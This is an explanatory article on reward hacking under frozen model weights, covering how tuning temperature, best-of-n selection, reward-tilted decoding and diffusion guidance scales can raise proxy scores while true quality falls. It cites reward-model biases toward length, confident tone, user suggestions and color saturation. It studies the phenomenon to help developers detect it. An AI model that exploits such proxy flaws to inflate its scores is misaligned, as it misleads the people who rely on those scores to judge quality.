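# Reward hacking when only decoding is optimized

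## Frozen weights, decoding settings and reward models

Reward hacking occurs when optimization raises a computable score while the quality the score stands for gets worse. Researchers have mostly studied it in training, where an algorithm adjusts a model's weights (the learned numbers that determine its behavior) to earn a higher score. But a generative model's output also depends on decoding, the procedure that turns the model's predictions into a finished text or image, and developers can optimize decoding while keeping the weights frozen. The question is whether this can still exploit flaws in the score.

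Suppose a team runs a question-answering assistant on a language model that it can't afford to retrain. It also has a reward model, a second network that gives each answer a score meant to predict how much people would like it. The team freezes the assistant's weights, tries ten sampling temperatures, and keeps the one with the highest average score. For each question, it then samples sixteen answers and shows the user the one with the highest score. The team doesn't worry about reward hacking because it reasons that the assistant can't learn an exploit if no signal from the reward model reaches its weights.

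Developers have good practical reasons to leave the weights frozen. *Test-Time Weak-to-Strong Alignment* (2026) points out that training ties each reward to one checkpoint (a saved version of the weights), so developers must repeat it for every new model, reward or version. *Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP* (Wang, Liu and Koike-Akino, 2026) describes decoding-time methods as a lightweight alternative or complement to reinforcement learning, one that can keep adapting as objectives change.

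### How a frozen model produces output

A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. Given the text so far, it computes a score for every token in its vocabulary. The decoder turns those scores into probabilities and picks a token, which joins the text, and the cycle repeats. Ji, Tutunov and colleagues (2026), in *Decoding as Optimisation on the Probability Simplex*, illustrate this with a vocabulary of three tokens, a, b and c, whose scores are 3, 2 and 0. Greedy decoding always takes a. Temperature sampling instead draws each token v with probability

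$$q(v) = \frac{e^{s(v)/\tau}}{\sum_u e^{s(u)/\tau}},$$

where $s(v)$ is the token's score and $\tau$ is the temperature. At $\tau = 1$ the three probabilities come to about 70.5%, 25.9% and 3.5%. At $\tau = 0.5$ they are 87.9%, 11.9% and 0.2%. The weights and the scores are the same in both cases.

Ji and colleagues show that rules like these are exact solutions to optimization problems. Temperature sampling maximizes the expected token score plus a bonus for spreading probability across tokens, and it becomes greedy decoding as the bonus shrinks to zero. So a decoder is already optimizing the model's own scores before anyone adds a reward.

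Image generators mostly work by diffusion. During training, developers add noise to images until nothing else is left, and the network learns to reverse the damage. To make a new image, the sampler starts from pure noise and removes a little at each step, so that, as Lai, Song and colleagues (2025) explain in *The Principles of Diffusion Models*, coarse structure appears first and detail later. The usual way to make the image follow a text prompt is to run the network twice per step, with and without the prompt, and exaggerate the difference. *Guidance Matters* (2026) gives the standard formula:

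$$\tilde\epsilon = \epsilon_{\text{uncond}} + \omega\,(\epsilon_{\text{cond}} - \epsilon_{\text{uncond}}).$$

Each $\epsilon$ is a prediction of the noise to remove, and $\omega$ is the guidance scale. At $\omega = 1$ the formula returns the prompted prediction, and larger values overshoot it.

Some newer language models use a form of diffusion that starts with masked positions and fills in several per step, in an order that the sampling rule determines. For all of these models, the base distribution consists of the outputs that the frozen weights produce under default decoding, and tuning the decoding shifts the outputs away from it.

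### Where reward models go wrong

A reward model for text is typically a language model that developers have fine-tuned to predict which of two answers a person would prefer, with an added output that returns a single number, the proxy reward. The true reward is the quality people want, which is expensive to measure because every data point needs a human judgment. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) used a reward model with 6 billion parameters, which they called the "gold" model, in place of human judges, and trained smaller proxies (3 million to 3 billion parameters) on its labels. Later experiments have often copied this method. It makes both rewards easy to compute for any output, but it can't detect mismatches between the gold model and real people.

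Proxies are inaccurate partly because good human labels are scarce and partly because aims such as safety are hard to express as a number. The best-known error is a bias toward length. According to *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026), longer responses are over-represented among the answers that annotators chose, so a reward model can learn to use length as a stand-in for quality.

These errors persist in recent models. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, tested five reward models, four of them at or near the state of the art. In one experiment, they used a language model to pad correct answers to grade-school math problems from an average of 171 words to 477. An unbiased reward model should pick the correct answer over a wrong one equally often at either length, but none of the five did. The oldest model rewarded padding. Several newer ones, whose developers had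 curated the training data to remove the preference for length, penalized it instead, sometimes enough to rank a concise wrong answer above a longer correct one.

Other biases concern tone. When Fein and colleagues put an expression of doubt in front of correct answers, the reward models' accuracy fell by 22.6% on average. When they added a user's wrong suggestion to questions a reward model had got right without it, the models favored the wrong answer between 24% and 63% of the time. The five reward models averaged 70.1% on the RewardBench 2 benchmark, which tests whether a reward model ranks good responses above bad ones. *RewardBench 2* (2025), which introduced the benchmark, found that it is a useful guide to how well a reward model picks among sampled answers. But an average reveals little about where the errors are, and optimization concentrates on the outputs with the highest scores.

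### A test for reward hacking

To say when optimization has gone too far, one needs a measure of how far it has gone. The usual choice is the KL divergence between the optimized output distribution $q$ and the base distribution $p$:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q \,\|\, p) = \sum_v q(v) \ln \frac{q(v)}{p(v)}.$$

The KL divergence of $q$ from $p$ is zero when the two distributions agree and grows as $q$ puts more probability where $p$ put little. In the three-token example, with temperature 1 as the base, lowering the temperature to 0.5 gives $0.879 \ln(0.879/0.705) + 0.119 \ln(0.119/0.259) + 0.002 \ln(0.002/0.035)$, or about 0.09 nats (the unit for natural logarithms). Greedy decoding, which always returns token a, gives $\ln(1/0.705)$, or about 0.35 nats.

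Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, build their definition on this. Let $\theta$ be a decoding parameter such that raising it increases both the expected proxy reward and the KL divergence from the base distribution. Reward hacking occurs if there is a threshold $\theta^\dagger$ beyond which the expected true reward is lower than it was at $\theta^\dagger$, even though the proxy reward and the divergence go on rising. They call $\theta^\dagger$ the hacking threshold. (They also prove that, for a family of methods, the true reward can change direction at most once.)

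Best-of-n sampling draws n outputs and returns the one with the highest proxy reward, and the number of candidates, n, fits this definition directly. Temperature fits less neatly because moving it either way from the default raises the divergence, while the proxy reward may go up or down. It therefore makes sense to order the temperature settings by increasing proxy reward and track how the true reward changes.

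*GARDO* (2025), a paper on training image models, uses a stricter definition. It counts a case as reward hacking only if a policy that maximizes the proxy reward does worse on the true reward than the original model. Suppose that as the proxy is optimized harder, the true reward rises from 0 to 0.6, then falls to 0.4 and stays there. Khalaf and colleagues would call that reward hacking, but *GARDO* would not, because 0.4 is still above the starting point. The looser definition is more useful for decoding, because a developer who can set n to any value wants to know where further increases start to reduce quality, not just whether the result still beats the original model.

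Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning produced far more KL divergence than best-of-n for a comparable effect on the rewards, and they warn against using KL divergence to compare amounts of optimization across methods. A policy can drift in ways unrelated to the reward, which increases the divergence without affecting the reward, while a small, targeted change can alter behavior a great deal.

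### Selecting on noise and leaving familiar ground

*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes several mechanisms by which a proxy that works on ordinary outputs can fail on the ones it scores highest. Two of them matter most here.

Regressional error comes from noise. If the proxy equals the true reward plus random error, then an output with a very high proxy score probably has high quality and also a lucky error. Auction theorists know this as the winner's curse: the highest bidder is likely to be someone who overestimated the prize. Gao and colleagues give the size of the effect for a true reward $X$ with a normal distribution and independent normal noise $Z$. With both means at zero, an output whose proxy score is $\hat{x}$ has expected true reward

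$$\hat{x} \cdot \frac{\mathrm{Var}(X)}{\mathrm{Var}(X) + \mathrm{Var}(Z)}.$$

If signal and noise have equal variance, a proxy score of 3 means an expected true reward of 1.5, and a proxy score of 4 means 2. Under these assumptions, more selection always raises the expected true reward, but by less than it raises the proxy score. Regressional error of this kind therefore can't produce reward hacking by the test above, because the expected true reward never falls.

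Extremal error occurs when optimization pushes outputs into a region where the relationship that the proxy learned no longer holds. In an example from Gao and colleagues, longer answers are always better within the reward model's training data, so the reward model learns to score longer answers higher at any length. Selection then favors answers well past the length at which more words help. Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish two ways this can happen. The proxy may be a simplification that was accurate enough over the observed range, like a straight line fitted to the early part of a curve. Or the relationship itself may change at some point, as when a wind gauge reads too low above its design speed. *Embedded Agency* (2019) likens the difference between regressional and extremal error to that between interpolation and extrapolation, and adds that extremal error is harder to anticipate because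 behavior changes sharply as optimization increases.

Gao and colleagues expect that extremal error mainly caused the declines in gold reward they measured. This is an interpretation of the curves, and they leave open that noise with a less convenient distribution also contributed. Neither mechanism requires a learner. In Manheim and Garrabrant's model, someone sets a cutoff on the proxy and accepts whatever scores above it.

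### Four ways to bring a reward into decoding

Decoding methods differ in how directly the reward affects each output. The effect is least direct when a developer uses average reward to pick a single global setting, such as one guidance scale for all prompts. The developer then does not use the reward to select individual outputs.

A learned controller comes closer to the case where only decoding is optimized. *Learning Unmasking Policies for Diffusion Language Models* (Jazbec, Olausson and colleagues, 2025) trains a small network to decide which masked positions to fill at each step, based on the language model's confidence about each position. The frozen language model serves as the controller's environment, and the controller is less than 0.01% of the model's size. *ReMaRL* (2026) extends the idea to a controller that can also re-mask earlier tokens so that the model predicts them again.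 Both systems apply the reward while training the controller.

The remaining methods consult the reward while producing the answer that the user will see. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) divides them into those that score complete responses and pick one, as best-of-n does, and those that alter the probabilities of the next token. The altered probability is proportional to

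$$\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t \mid x, y_{1:t-1})\, e^{\,w\, r(x,\, y_{1:t})},$$

that is, the frozen model's probability for token $y_t$, given the prompt $x$ and the text so far, times the exponential of the reward $r$ with a strength $w$. The result is a tilted distribution. In the three-token example at temperature 1, suppose the reward gives c a 2 and the others 0, with $w = 1$. The probability of c then rises from 3.5% to 21%. ARGS, a method that *Reward Shaping for (Inference-Time) Alignment* (2026) examines, belongs to this group.

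| Mechanism | What is optimized | When the reward is consulted | Example |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One global setting | A number that applies to every output | During tuning, as an average over many outputs | Picking a guidance scale by mean preference score |
| A controller for each step | A small separate network | During the controller's training, after each complete output | A learned order for filling masked tokens |
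| Selection among finished outputs | The choice of which candidate to return | At use, once per candidate | Best-of-n |
| Reward inside each step | The probabilities or the denoising update at that step | At use, throughout generation | ARGS |

*ReNO* (Eyring, Karthik and colleagues, 2024), an image technique, falls between the last two rows. It scores a finished image, works out how to change the starting noise to raise the score, and generates again from the adjusted noise, up to 50 times per image.

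### Why freezing the weights looks safe

There is an argument for the team's position in the opening case. Exploits accumulate during training. An update that makes a flattering phrase more likely on one prompt also affects the next prompt, and thousands of updates compound. Decoding leaves the model unchanged, so each answer starts from the same base distribution, whatever quirk of the reward model helped the previous answer win. A learned controller keeps what it learns, but it is tiny, and in the design of Jazbec and colleagues it chooses only where to unmask, while the frozen model generates the words.

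The frozen model also limits the output, because best-of-n can return only text the model itself wrote. Gao and colleagues describe the method as searching very locally around the original policy. If the model seldom writes the strange text on which a reward model fails, a handful of samples should contain few such failures.

Eyring and colleagues regard fine-tuning on a reward as especially prone to hacking. They argue that with frozen parameters and a well-calibrated model, the images "should not exhibit reward hacking" as long as the starting noise stays close to its usual distribution. Because they accept that naive noise optimization can collapse, their method also limits the number of steps, penalizes unusual noise and combines several reward models. *MIRA* (2025), however, reports that noise optimization can yield high-scoring images that ignore the user's prompt. The disagreement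 is over the condition on the noise, since according to *MIRA*, this sort of optimization works by pushing the model toward images it would not normally produce.

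## Tuning temperature and other global sampling settings

The team in the opening case first chose a temperature based on its average score, which is the least direct way to use a reward in decoding.

### What the settings change

The formula for temperature sampling, a softmax, has a second form that uses only $p(v)$, the probability of token $v$ at temperature 1. At temperature $T$, the probability of the token becomes

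$$q_T(v) = \frac{p(v)^{1/T}}{\sum_u p(u)^{1/T}}.$$

This form shows that temperature only makes the model's likelier continuations more or less dominant. In the three-token example, a is 2.7 times as likely as b at temperature 1, 7.4 times as likely at 0.5 and 1.6 times as likely at 2, but the order of the tokens never changes. Since the formula contains no reward, temperature can't favor a phrase just because a reward model overrates it.

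Two other common settings cut off unlikely tokens. Top-k sampling keeps the k most probable tokens and rescales their probabilities to sum to one. Top-p sampling keeps the smallest set of top tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p. In the example, k = 2 removes c and leaves a with 73.1% and b with 26.9%. Setting p = 0.9 has the same effect, but p = 0.7 leaves only a, because a alone has 70.5%. Holtzman, Buys and colleagues (2019) proposed top-p in *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* because no fixed k suits every context. Sometimes hundreds of next words are reasonable, and sometimes only one or two are. In the optimization framework of Ji and colleagues, both rules add a constraint on which tokens may receive any probability.

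The reward is used only when a developer compares settings on a set of test prompts. Picking one of 20 settings passes at most $\log_2 20$, or about 4.3, bits of information from the reward model to the decoder, however many prompts the test contains. This is too little information to specify an elaborate exploit. But a badly chosen setting can still make every output a little worse, and either chance or bias can lead to a bad choice.

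### Choosing a setting by luck

Suppose the average score of each setting carries a random error with standard deviation $s$. The winner will tend to be a setting with a lucky error. If the errors are roughly normal, the winner's expected error among $K$ settings is at most

$$s\sqrt{2 \ln K},$$

even when the errors are correlated. For 20 settings this comes to about 2.4$s$, and for 40 settings to about 2.7$s$. The same bound limits the damage: on average, the winner's real mean proxy reward is no further than this below that of the best setting.

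The error also shrinks as the test grows. If scores vary from prompt to prompt with a standard deviation of 1 point, then $s$ is 0.1 with 100 prompts and 0.01 with 10,000. For 20 settings, the bound falls from 0.24 points to 0.024.

Searching more settings for one sampler than for its rivals can make it look better than it is, as a dispute over the min-p sampler shows. Min-p drops tokens whose probability is below a set fraction of the top token's, and the 2024 paper that introduced it reported better quality and diversity than other samplers. In *Min-p, Max Exaggeration*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and Denisov-Blanch (2025) re-examined the evidence and found that, for the comparisons scored by a language model, min-p's developers had tried about twice as many settings for min-p as for top-p, and about ten times as many as for plain temperature sampling. They also found that the developers had reported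 the higher of two win rates for min-p (52.01% rather than 50.14%) and the lower of two for top-p (50.07% rather than 50.43%).

Schaeffer and colleagues then ran their own sweep on grade-school math problems, with 31 temperatures and six values of each sampler's extra parameter. When they compared each sampler's best result from an equal number of settings, min-p was largely indistinguishable from the others, though it came out ahead on 2 of 12 models with one prompt format. A larger search can also find settings that are genuinely better, so luck may not explain all of the original gap. Because the samplers performed about equally, the uneven search exaggerated min-p's merits but didn't steer anyone toward much worse text.

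### Choosing a setting with a biased proxy

Bias is a different matter, because a larger test does nothing to reduce it. Suppose the team's reward model overrates stock phrasing and adds up to 2 points on a ten-point scale, in proportion to how much of an answer consists of it. Lower temperatures produce more stock phrasing. With invented numbers, three temperatures might compare like this:

| Temperature | True reward | Stock phrasing | Points added by bias | Proxy reward |
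| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.3 | 6.6 | 80% | 1.6 | 8.2 |
| 0.7 | 7.0 | 50% | 1.0 | 8.0 |
| 1.0 | 6.8 | 20% | 0.4 | 7.2 |

The team picks 0.3, which has the highest proxy reward but the lowest true reward of the three settings. As the proxy reward rises from 7.2 to 8.0 to 8.2, the true reward goes from 6.8 to 7.0 to 6.6, so this is reward hacking under the test described earlier. If 1.0 was the default, the team would have done better to keep it.

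Testing on more prompts makes the team more likely to choose the wrong setting. If proxy scores vary between answers with a standard deviation of 2 points, a team that tests 100 prompts per setting will choose 0.7, the right setting, about 24% of the time because of noise. With 10,000 prompts per setting, it will choose 0.3 almost every time.

Leaving noise aside, the true reward the team loses is at most the difference in the reward model's bias between the chosen setting and the best one. Here that difference is 0.6 points, and the actual loss is 0.4. So a reward model that overrated every temperature equally would do no harm, because only errors that change with temperature can lead the team to a worse setting.

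Language models used as judges may favor text sampled at lower temperatures. Lowering the temperature generally produces text with lower perplexity, which means the text is more predictable to a language model. Stureborg, Alikaniotis and Suhara (2024), in *Large Language Models are Inconsistent and Biased Evaluators*, compared the ratings that GPT-4 and human experts gave to the same news summaries. The summaries that GPT-4 gave the top mark for coherence had an average perplexity of 5.34, against 6.36 for those the experts gave the top mark. Among summaries rated 2 out of 5, the averages were 8.15 for GPT-4 and 6.80 for the experts. GPT-4's marks thus followed predictability more closely than the experts' did. *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2024) found the same tendency in most of the language models it tested as judges, and suggests that judges favor their own writing because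 it is more predictable to them.

That explanation is in dispute. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) found that judges' preference for their own selections was no longer significant after controlling for the quality of the selections and the severity of each judge. It concluded that familiarity did not substantially drive self-preference in its setting. This weakens familiarity as an explanation for why judges favor their own work, but it doesn't refute the link between perplexity and ratings that Stureborg and colleagues measured.

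### When likelihood is the proxy

The clearest case of a proxy diverging from quality when only decoding is optimized comes from older research in which the proxy was the model's own likelihood. Holtzman and colleagues applied beam search, which keeps several partial texts at each step and looks for the most probable continuation, to GPT-2, a model from 2019. Given the opening of a story about unicorns in the Andes, GPT-2 kept repeating the name of a Mexican university. With a wider search, it stopped without writing anything. They also found that each repetition of a phrase made the next more probable, which helps explain why the loops continue.

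In *Trading Off Diversity and Quality in Natural Language Generation*, Zhang, Duckworth and colleagues (2020) asked 146 crowdworkers to rate GPT-2 continuations that covered a wide range of likelihoods. Ratings rose with log-likelihood up to about −58 for a 30-token continuation and then fell. Zhang and colleagues call this decline the likelihood trap. One continuation with a log-likelihood of −14 mostly repeated its own prompt. Fewer than 0.5% of ordinary samples had a high enough likelihood to fall into the trap, so someone who sampled only at the default temperature would seldom have seen the problem.

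This resembles reward hacking, with likelihood as the proxy and human ratings as the true reward. But it doesn't carry over directly to a current assistant with a reward model, because few developers would choose likelihood as their measure of quality and newer models repeat themselves much less. In a later test on Llama 3, even greedy decoding had a repetition rate of only 0.36%.

Papagiannis, Grama and Szpankowski (2026), in *The Optimal Decoder is Tilted Temperature*, work out when likelihood is a good guide. They look for the sampling distribution that gives the best chance that at least one of k attempts will pass a check, such as a program's unit tests. They add a minimum amount of randomness and a limit on how implausible the output may be under the original model. For each next token $w$, the solution has the form

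$$q(w) \propto \left(p(w)\, e^{\eta V(w)}\right)^{1/T},$$

where $V(w)$ reflects how likely the text is to pass eventually if it continues with $w$, and $\eta$ sets how much that counts. Plain temperature sampling drops the $V$ term. This costs little if a complete output's log-probability rises in step with its chance of passing (and if the choice of token has a limited effect on the remaining correction). GPT-2's most likely continuations clearly violated the first condition.

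Papagiannis and colleagues also prove that, under a natural rule for how much randomness to allow, the best temperature rises with the number of attempts. Without their two constraints, the optimum would put all its probability on the highest-scoring output, which they note would exploit an imperfect checker. Changing the temperature alone can't target that output, because temperature doesn't depend on the checker's scores for individual outputs.

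### Temperatures that depend on the context

A single temperature is often a poor compromise, since math problems need less randomness than stories do. In *Adaptive Decoding via Latent Preference Optimization*, Dhuliawala, Kulikov and colleagues (2024) froze an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model and trained a small network to choose the temperature from the model's internal state. One version chooses once per prompt and another chooses at every token.

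To train the network, they sampled several answers to each prompt at different temperatures. They scored stories and answers to general instructions with a reward model called ArmoRM, and checked math answers against the correct solutions. They then trained the network to make the temperature that produced the best answer more likely relative to the one that produced the worst. The network learned to pick low temperatures for math, high ones for stories and mostly intermediate ones for general instructions. In another test, the model had to start every sentence of a story with "Ab". The per-token version averaged a temperature of 0.21 on the first token of a sentence and 0.55 on the rest.

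On general instructions, the per-prompt version beat each fixed temperature in between 50.8% and 54.9% of comparisons. But ArmoRM supplied the scores for both training and these comparisons, so an exploited bias would look like an improvement. On math, where answers were scored by correctness, the same version only equaled greedy decoding, at 81.59%. When Dhuliawala and colleagues took a majority vote over eight answers, the per-token version did slightly better than the best fixed temperature (87.95% against 87.46%). This pattern doesn't prove that the network exploited ArmoRM, since greedy decoding was already the best fixed setting for single math answers and left little room for improvement. But the experiment couldn't have detected hacking on the tasks where it was possible.

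Other designs do not use a reward model. *The End of Manual Decoding* (2025) trains small add-on networks to predict temperature and top-p for each token, using the ordinary next-token prediction loss. *Look Inward to Explore Outward* (2026) uses a reward, but it trains a temperature policy alongside the policy that writes the tokens, so it is not a frozen-weight method.

Kong and Lin (2026), in *Read the Room Before Your Model Generates*, set the temperature according to the social situation a prompt implies. Their system, Scenario-Actor, places the prompt between poles such as "rigorous" and "brainstorming" and blends the temperatures Kong and Lin assigned to the poles by hand. They compared it with fixed temperatures on AlpacaEval, where a language model judges answers to open-ended instructions, and on grade-school math.

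| Decoding | AlpacaEval win rate | Math accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Greedy | 22.87% | 77.18% |
| Temperature 0.5 | 23.63% | 69.52% |
| Temperature 0.7 | 25.68% | 69.07% |
| Temperature 1.0 | 23.42% | 62.40% |
| Temperature 1.5 | 8.60% | 45.19% |
| Scenario-Actor | 30.03% | 65.28% |

A developer who tuned a single temperature on AlpacaEval would choose 0.7 and lose about eight points on math compared with greedy decoding. Scenario-Actor loses more, because it classed only 5% of the math problems as rigorous and set temperatures above 0.8. Both losses come from optimizing too narrow a score, but the AlpacaEval and math scores measure different tasks, so the losses don't show that the judge made errors. On 50 AlpacaEval examples, Kong and Lin found that the judge agreed with each of two human annotators 86% of the time, while the annotators agreed with each other 80% of the time. Fifty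 examples are too few to tell whether the judge's errors change with temperature.

### Temperature sweeps with human ratings

There is little direct evidence that tuning temperature alone can cause reward hacking. The best test would generate outputs at several temperatures and have both a proxy and people score them. In the closest published sweep, the two agreed. Parupudi, Ponnada and colleagues (2026), in *Before and After Temperature*, generated responses to 500 creative prompts at temperatures of 0.3, 0.8 and 1.5. Two language models ranked all the responses, and three co-authors ranked those for 150 of the prompts without knowing which temperature had produced each one.

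Both the language models and the people ranked temperature 1.5 last almost every time. The language models ranked 0.8 slightly above 0.3, and the people ranked the two nearly equally. The averaged ranking from the language models correlated more strongly with the human majority (0.83) than the human raters did with one another (0.77). However, this was an easy test for the proxy, because the text at 1.5 was incoherent and Parupudi and colleagues had told the judges to penalize incoherence. A wrong choice between 0.3 and 0.8 would have made little difference.

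Deliberately optimizing these settings has also had modest effects. *Code Red!* (2025) used an automatic optimizer to try to make ten models respond more harmfully by tuning temperature, top-p, top-k and a repetition penalty, but found no large change after ten steps.

One small experiment hints at a temperature-dependent bias in language-model judges. In *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (Tiwari, 2026), nine people and two language models scored 300 GPT-2 answers from 0 to 100. Both models scored too high overall, LLaMA-3-8B by 23 points and Qwen2.5-7B by 9.5, and both were least accurate on low-temperature answers. LLaMA's average error was 32.0 points at low temperature and 24.3 at high temperature, and Qwen's was 22.1 and 14.7. If the extra error at low temperature also comes from scoring too high, then tuning on these judges would favor low temperatures more than people would.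 But these are absolute errors, which also count scores that are too low, and Tiwari treats the comparison between temperatures as descriptive. Even a real bias would lead to the wrong setting only if it were larger than the difference in quality that people saw between the temperatures.

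## Raising the guidance scale

Like temperature, the guidance scale is a single number that applies to every prompt, so tuning it passes equally little information to the sampler. But raising it makes images follow the prompt more closely and gives them stronger colors, and common image reward models give higher scores for both. It is the clearest example of a single decoding setting that exploits a learned score.

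### Where the formula comes from

A diffusion network's noise prediction indicates how to make a noisy image $z$ more probable. At noise level $\sigma$, the prediction approximates $-\sigma \nabla_z \log p(z)$, so removing the predicted noise moves the image toward higher probability. With a prompt $c$, the same holds for $p(z \mid c)$. Subtracting one prediction from the other gives

$$\epsilon_{\text{cond}} - \epsilon_{\text{uncond}} \approx -\sigma \nabla_z \log \frac{p(z \mid c)}{p(z)}.$$

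By Bayes' rule, the fraction is proportional to $p(c \mid z)$, the probability of the prompt given the image. Exaggerating the difference therefore pushes sampling toward images from which the prompt is easier to guess. Ho and Salimans (2022), in *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance*, call the fraction an implicit classifier because nobody trains a separate one. Developers blank out the prompt for a small share of the training examples (10% or 20% worked about equally well), so one network learns to predict both with and without the prompt.

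In the ideal case, guidance at scale $\omega$ aims for a distribution proportional to

$$p(z \mid c)\; p(c \mid z)^{\,\omega - 1}.$$

This is a tilted distribution whose reward is $\log p(c \mid z)$ and whose strength is $\omega - 1$. Suppose two images are equally probable given the prompt, but the implicit classifier gives the prompt a probability of 0.9 for one and 0.6 for the other. The tilt makes the first image about 6 times as probable as the second at $\omega = 5.5$, and about 2,200 times as probable at $\omega = 20$. Ho and Salimans caution that the difference between two real networks' outputs is not, in general, the gradient of any classifier, so the formula is only a guide to what a sampler does.

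An earlier method, classifier guidance, added the gradient of a separately trained image classifier. Samplers can add a reward model's gradient in much the same way. Ho and Salimans asked whether classifier guidance did well on classifier-based quality measures only because it was attacking a classifier. Their own method uses no outside classifier, yet under strong guidance the Inception Score still improved while FID worsened. The Inception Score is high when an image classifier recognizes the images with confidence. FID compares the statistics of generated images with those of real ones, and lower is better. On ImageNet, a collection of labeled photographs, raising $\omega$ from 1 to 1.3 improved FID from 7.27 to 2.43 and the Inception Score from 82 to 158. At $\omega = 5$ the Inception Score had reached 421, but FID had worsened to 21.53. Part of that decline comes from lost variety, which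 FID penalizes but which can't be seen in a single image.

### Why the colors saturate

The guidance formula works equally well on the network's prediction of the finished image. If a pixel's brightness can run from −1 to 1, and the network predicts 0.25 without the prompt and 0.30 with it, the guided value at $\omega = 5.5$ is $0.25 + 5.5 \times 0.05 = 0.525$. At $\omega = 20$ it is 1.25, which no training image contains.

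Saharia, Chan and colleagues (2022) found in *Photorealistic Text-to-Image Diffusion Models with Deep Language Understanding* that high guidance scales pushed the predictions of Google's Imagen model outside the range of the training data. Because the sampler feeds each result back into the network, the errors carried over into later steps. The images followed the prompt better but looked highly saturated and unnatural, and sampling sometimes diverged. Clipping the predictions to that range prevented blank images but not oversaturation. Rescaling each prediction whenever too many of its pixels went out of range worked better.

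Sadat, Hilliges and Weber (2024), in *Eliminating Oversaturation and Artifacts of High Guidance Scales in Diffusion Models*, locate the problem more exactly. They split the difference between the prompted and unprompted predictions into a part parallel to the prompted image $D$ and a part perpendicular to it. When the parallel part $\Delta_{\parallel}$ points the same way as $D$, adding it multiplies every pixel value by

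$$1 + (\omega - 1)\,\frac{\|\Delta_{\parallel}\|}{\|D\|}.$$

If the parallel part is 5% as long as $D$, the multiplier is about 1.2 at a scale of 5.5 and 1.95 at a scale of 20. The multiplier acts like an increase in contrast at every step. Most of the improvement in quality comes from the perpendicular part.

Their method, adaptive projected guidance (APG), drops the parallel part, limits the length of each update, and steers away from the direction of earlier updates. On the image generator Stable Diffusion XL at a scale of 15, APG cut average saturation from 0.28 to 0.18 and improved FID slightly, from 26.29 to 25.35. In a separate check on Stable Diffusion, a standard measure of how well images match their prompts stayed at 0.31, so an image doesn't have to be oversaturated to follow its prompt.

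Song and Lai (2025), in *Rethinking Oversaturation in Classifier-Free Guidance via Low Frequency*, offer another explanation, that redundant low-frequency information (broad areas of color and brightness) accumulates over the steps. The two explanations are compatible, since amplifying the whole image also amplifies its low-frequency information.

### Preference scores at higher scales

*Guidance Matters* tested how raising the guidance scale affects the scores. Its main experiments used Stable Diffusion XL with a default scale of 5.5, and others used Stable Diffusion 2.1, Stable Diffusion 3.5 and DiT-XL/2, a model that generates images from class labels. The prompts included 100 from the Pick-a-Pic dataset, 200 from DrawBench and 3,200 from the Human Preference Dataset. Three of the metrics, HPS v2, ImageReward and PickScore, are reward models trained on people's choices between images.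 CLIPScore measures how similar an image is to its prompt, and the aesthetic score is based on the image alone.

For the prompt "An astronaut riding a horse", HPS v2 rose from 31.45 at a scale of 5.5 to 32.23 at 10, 32.57 at 15 and 32.60 at 20, even though the image deteriorated. That is one prompt, but across the Pick-a-Pic prompts every metric in the sweep except PickScore and the aesthetic score also rose with the scale between 5.5 and 20. The averages for ordinary guidance on those prompts show the pattern, with some irregularities:

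| Guidance scale | HPS v2 | ImageReward | PickScore | Aesthetic score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5.5 | 28.51 | 0.845 | 22.50 | 6.112 |
| 8.91 | 29.05 | 0.990 | 22.64 | 6.103 |
| 13.51 | 28.80 | 0.909 | 22.40 | 6.003 |
| 15.05 | 29.30 | 1.032 | 22.61 | 5.992 |

HPS v2 and ImageReward are above their default values in every later row, while the aesthetic score falls throughout. The dip at 13.51 may reflect different sampler settings, because the runs above 5.5 were comparisons for different methods. PickScore shows no steady trend here, but the discussion in *Guidance Matters* lists it among the metrics that large scales affect heavily.

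Better prompt-following could explain some of the increase, so *Guidance Matters* also tested color alone by changing only the saturation of 20 real photographs. HPS v2 rose significantly with saturation for 14 of them, and so did ImageReward. The reward models were therefore responding to color in those photographs.

Checking one reward model against another may not reveal the problem. A team that tuned the scale on HPS v2 and then checked the result with ImageReward would see both scores rise. HPS v3, a newer model, also gave ordinary guidance higher average scores at larger scales (6.84 at the default and 7.62 at 15.05). *Follow-Your-Preference* (2025), a study of image editing, suggests that HPS v2 and many other reward models share biases, because a model trained on data selected with HPS v2 outscored most competitors on public reward models.

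### The effective guidance scale

The bias matters for research as well as for tuning, because many papers propose new samplers and use preference models to show that they beat ordinary guidance. A new sampler can win simply by applying stronger guidance under another name. To detect this, *Guidance Matters* computes an effective guidance scale. Let $\Delta\epsilon = \epsilon_{\text{cond}} - \epsilon_{\text{uncond}}$, and let $\tilde\epsilon^{*}$ be the noise prediction that the new method uses at some step. The effective scale at that step is

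$$\omega^{e} = \frac{\langle \tilde\epsilon^{*} - \epsilon_{\text{uncond}},\ \Delta\epsilon \rangle}{\|\Delta\epsilon\|^2}.$$

Suppose predictions had only two components, with $\Delta\epsilon = (1, 0)$, and a method moved the prediction by $(9, 4)$ from the unprompted one. Its effective scale would be 9. Setting the scale of ordinary guidance to 9 would reproduce the first component of that move but not the second. Averaging the effective scale over all steps gives a single value for the method, and the fair baseline is ordinary guidance at that scale.

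These are the win rates on HPS v2 for eight methods with Stable Diffusion XL and the 100 Pick-a-Pic prompts. A win means HPS v2 scored the method's image higher than the one from ordinary guidance.

| Method | Effective scale | Wins against guidance at 5.5 | Wins against guidance at the effective scale |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Z-Sampling | 13.51 | 90% | 74% |
| CFG++ | 8.91 | 82% | 68% |
| SAG | 8.14 | 75% | 59% |
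| TDG | 8.27 | 62% | 48% |
| PAG | 5.98 | 61% | 48% |
| SEG | 6.10 | 60% | 56% |
| FreeU | 7.47 | 52% | 42% |
| APG | 15.05 | 20% | 20% |

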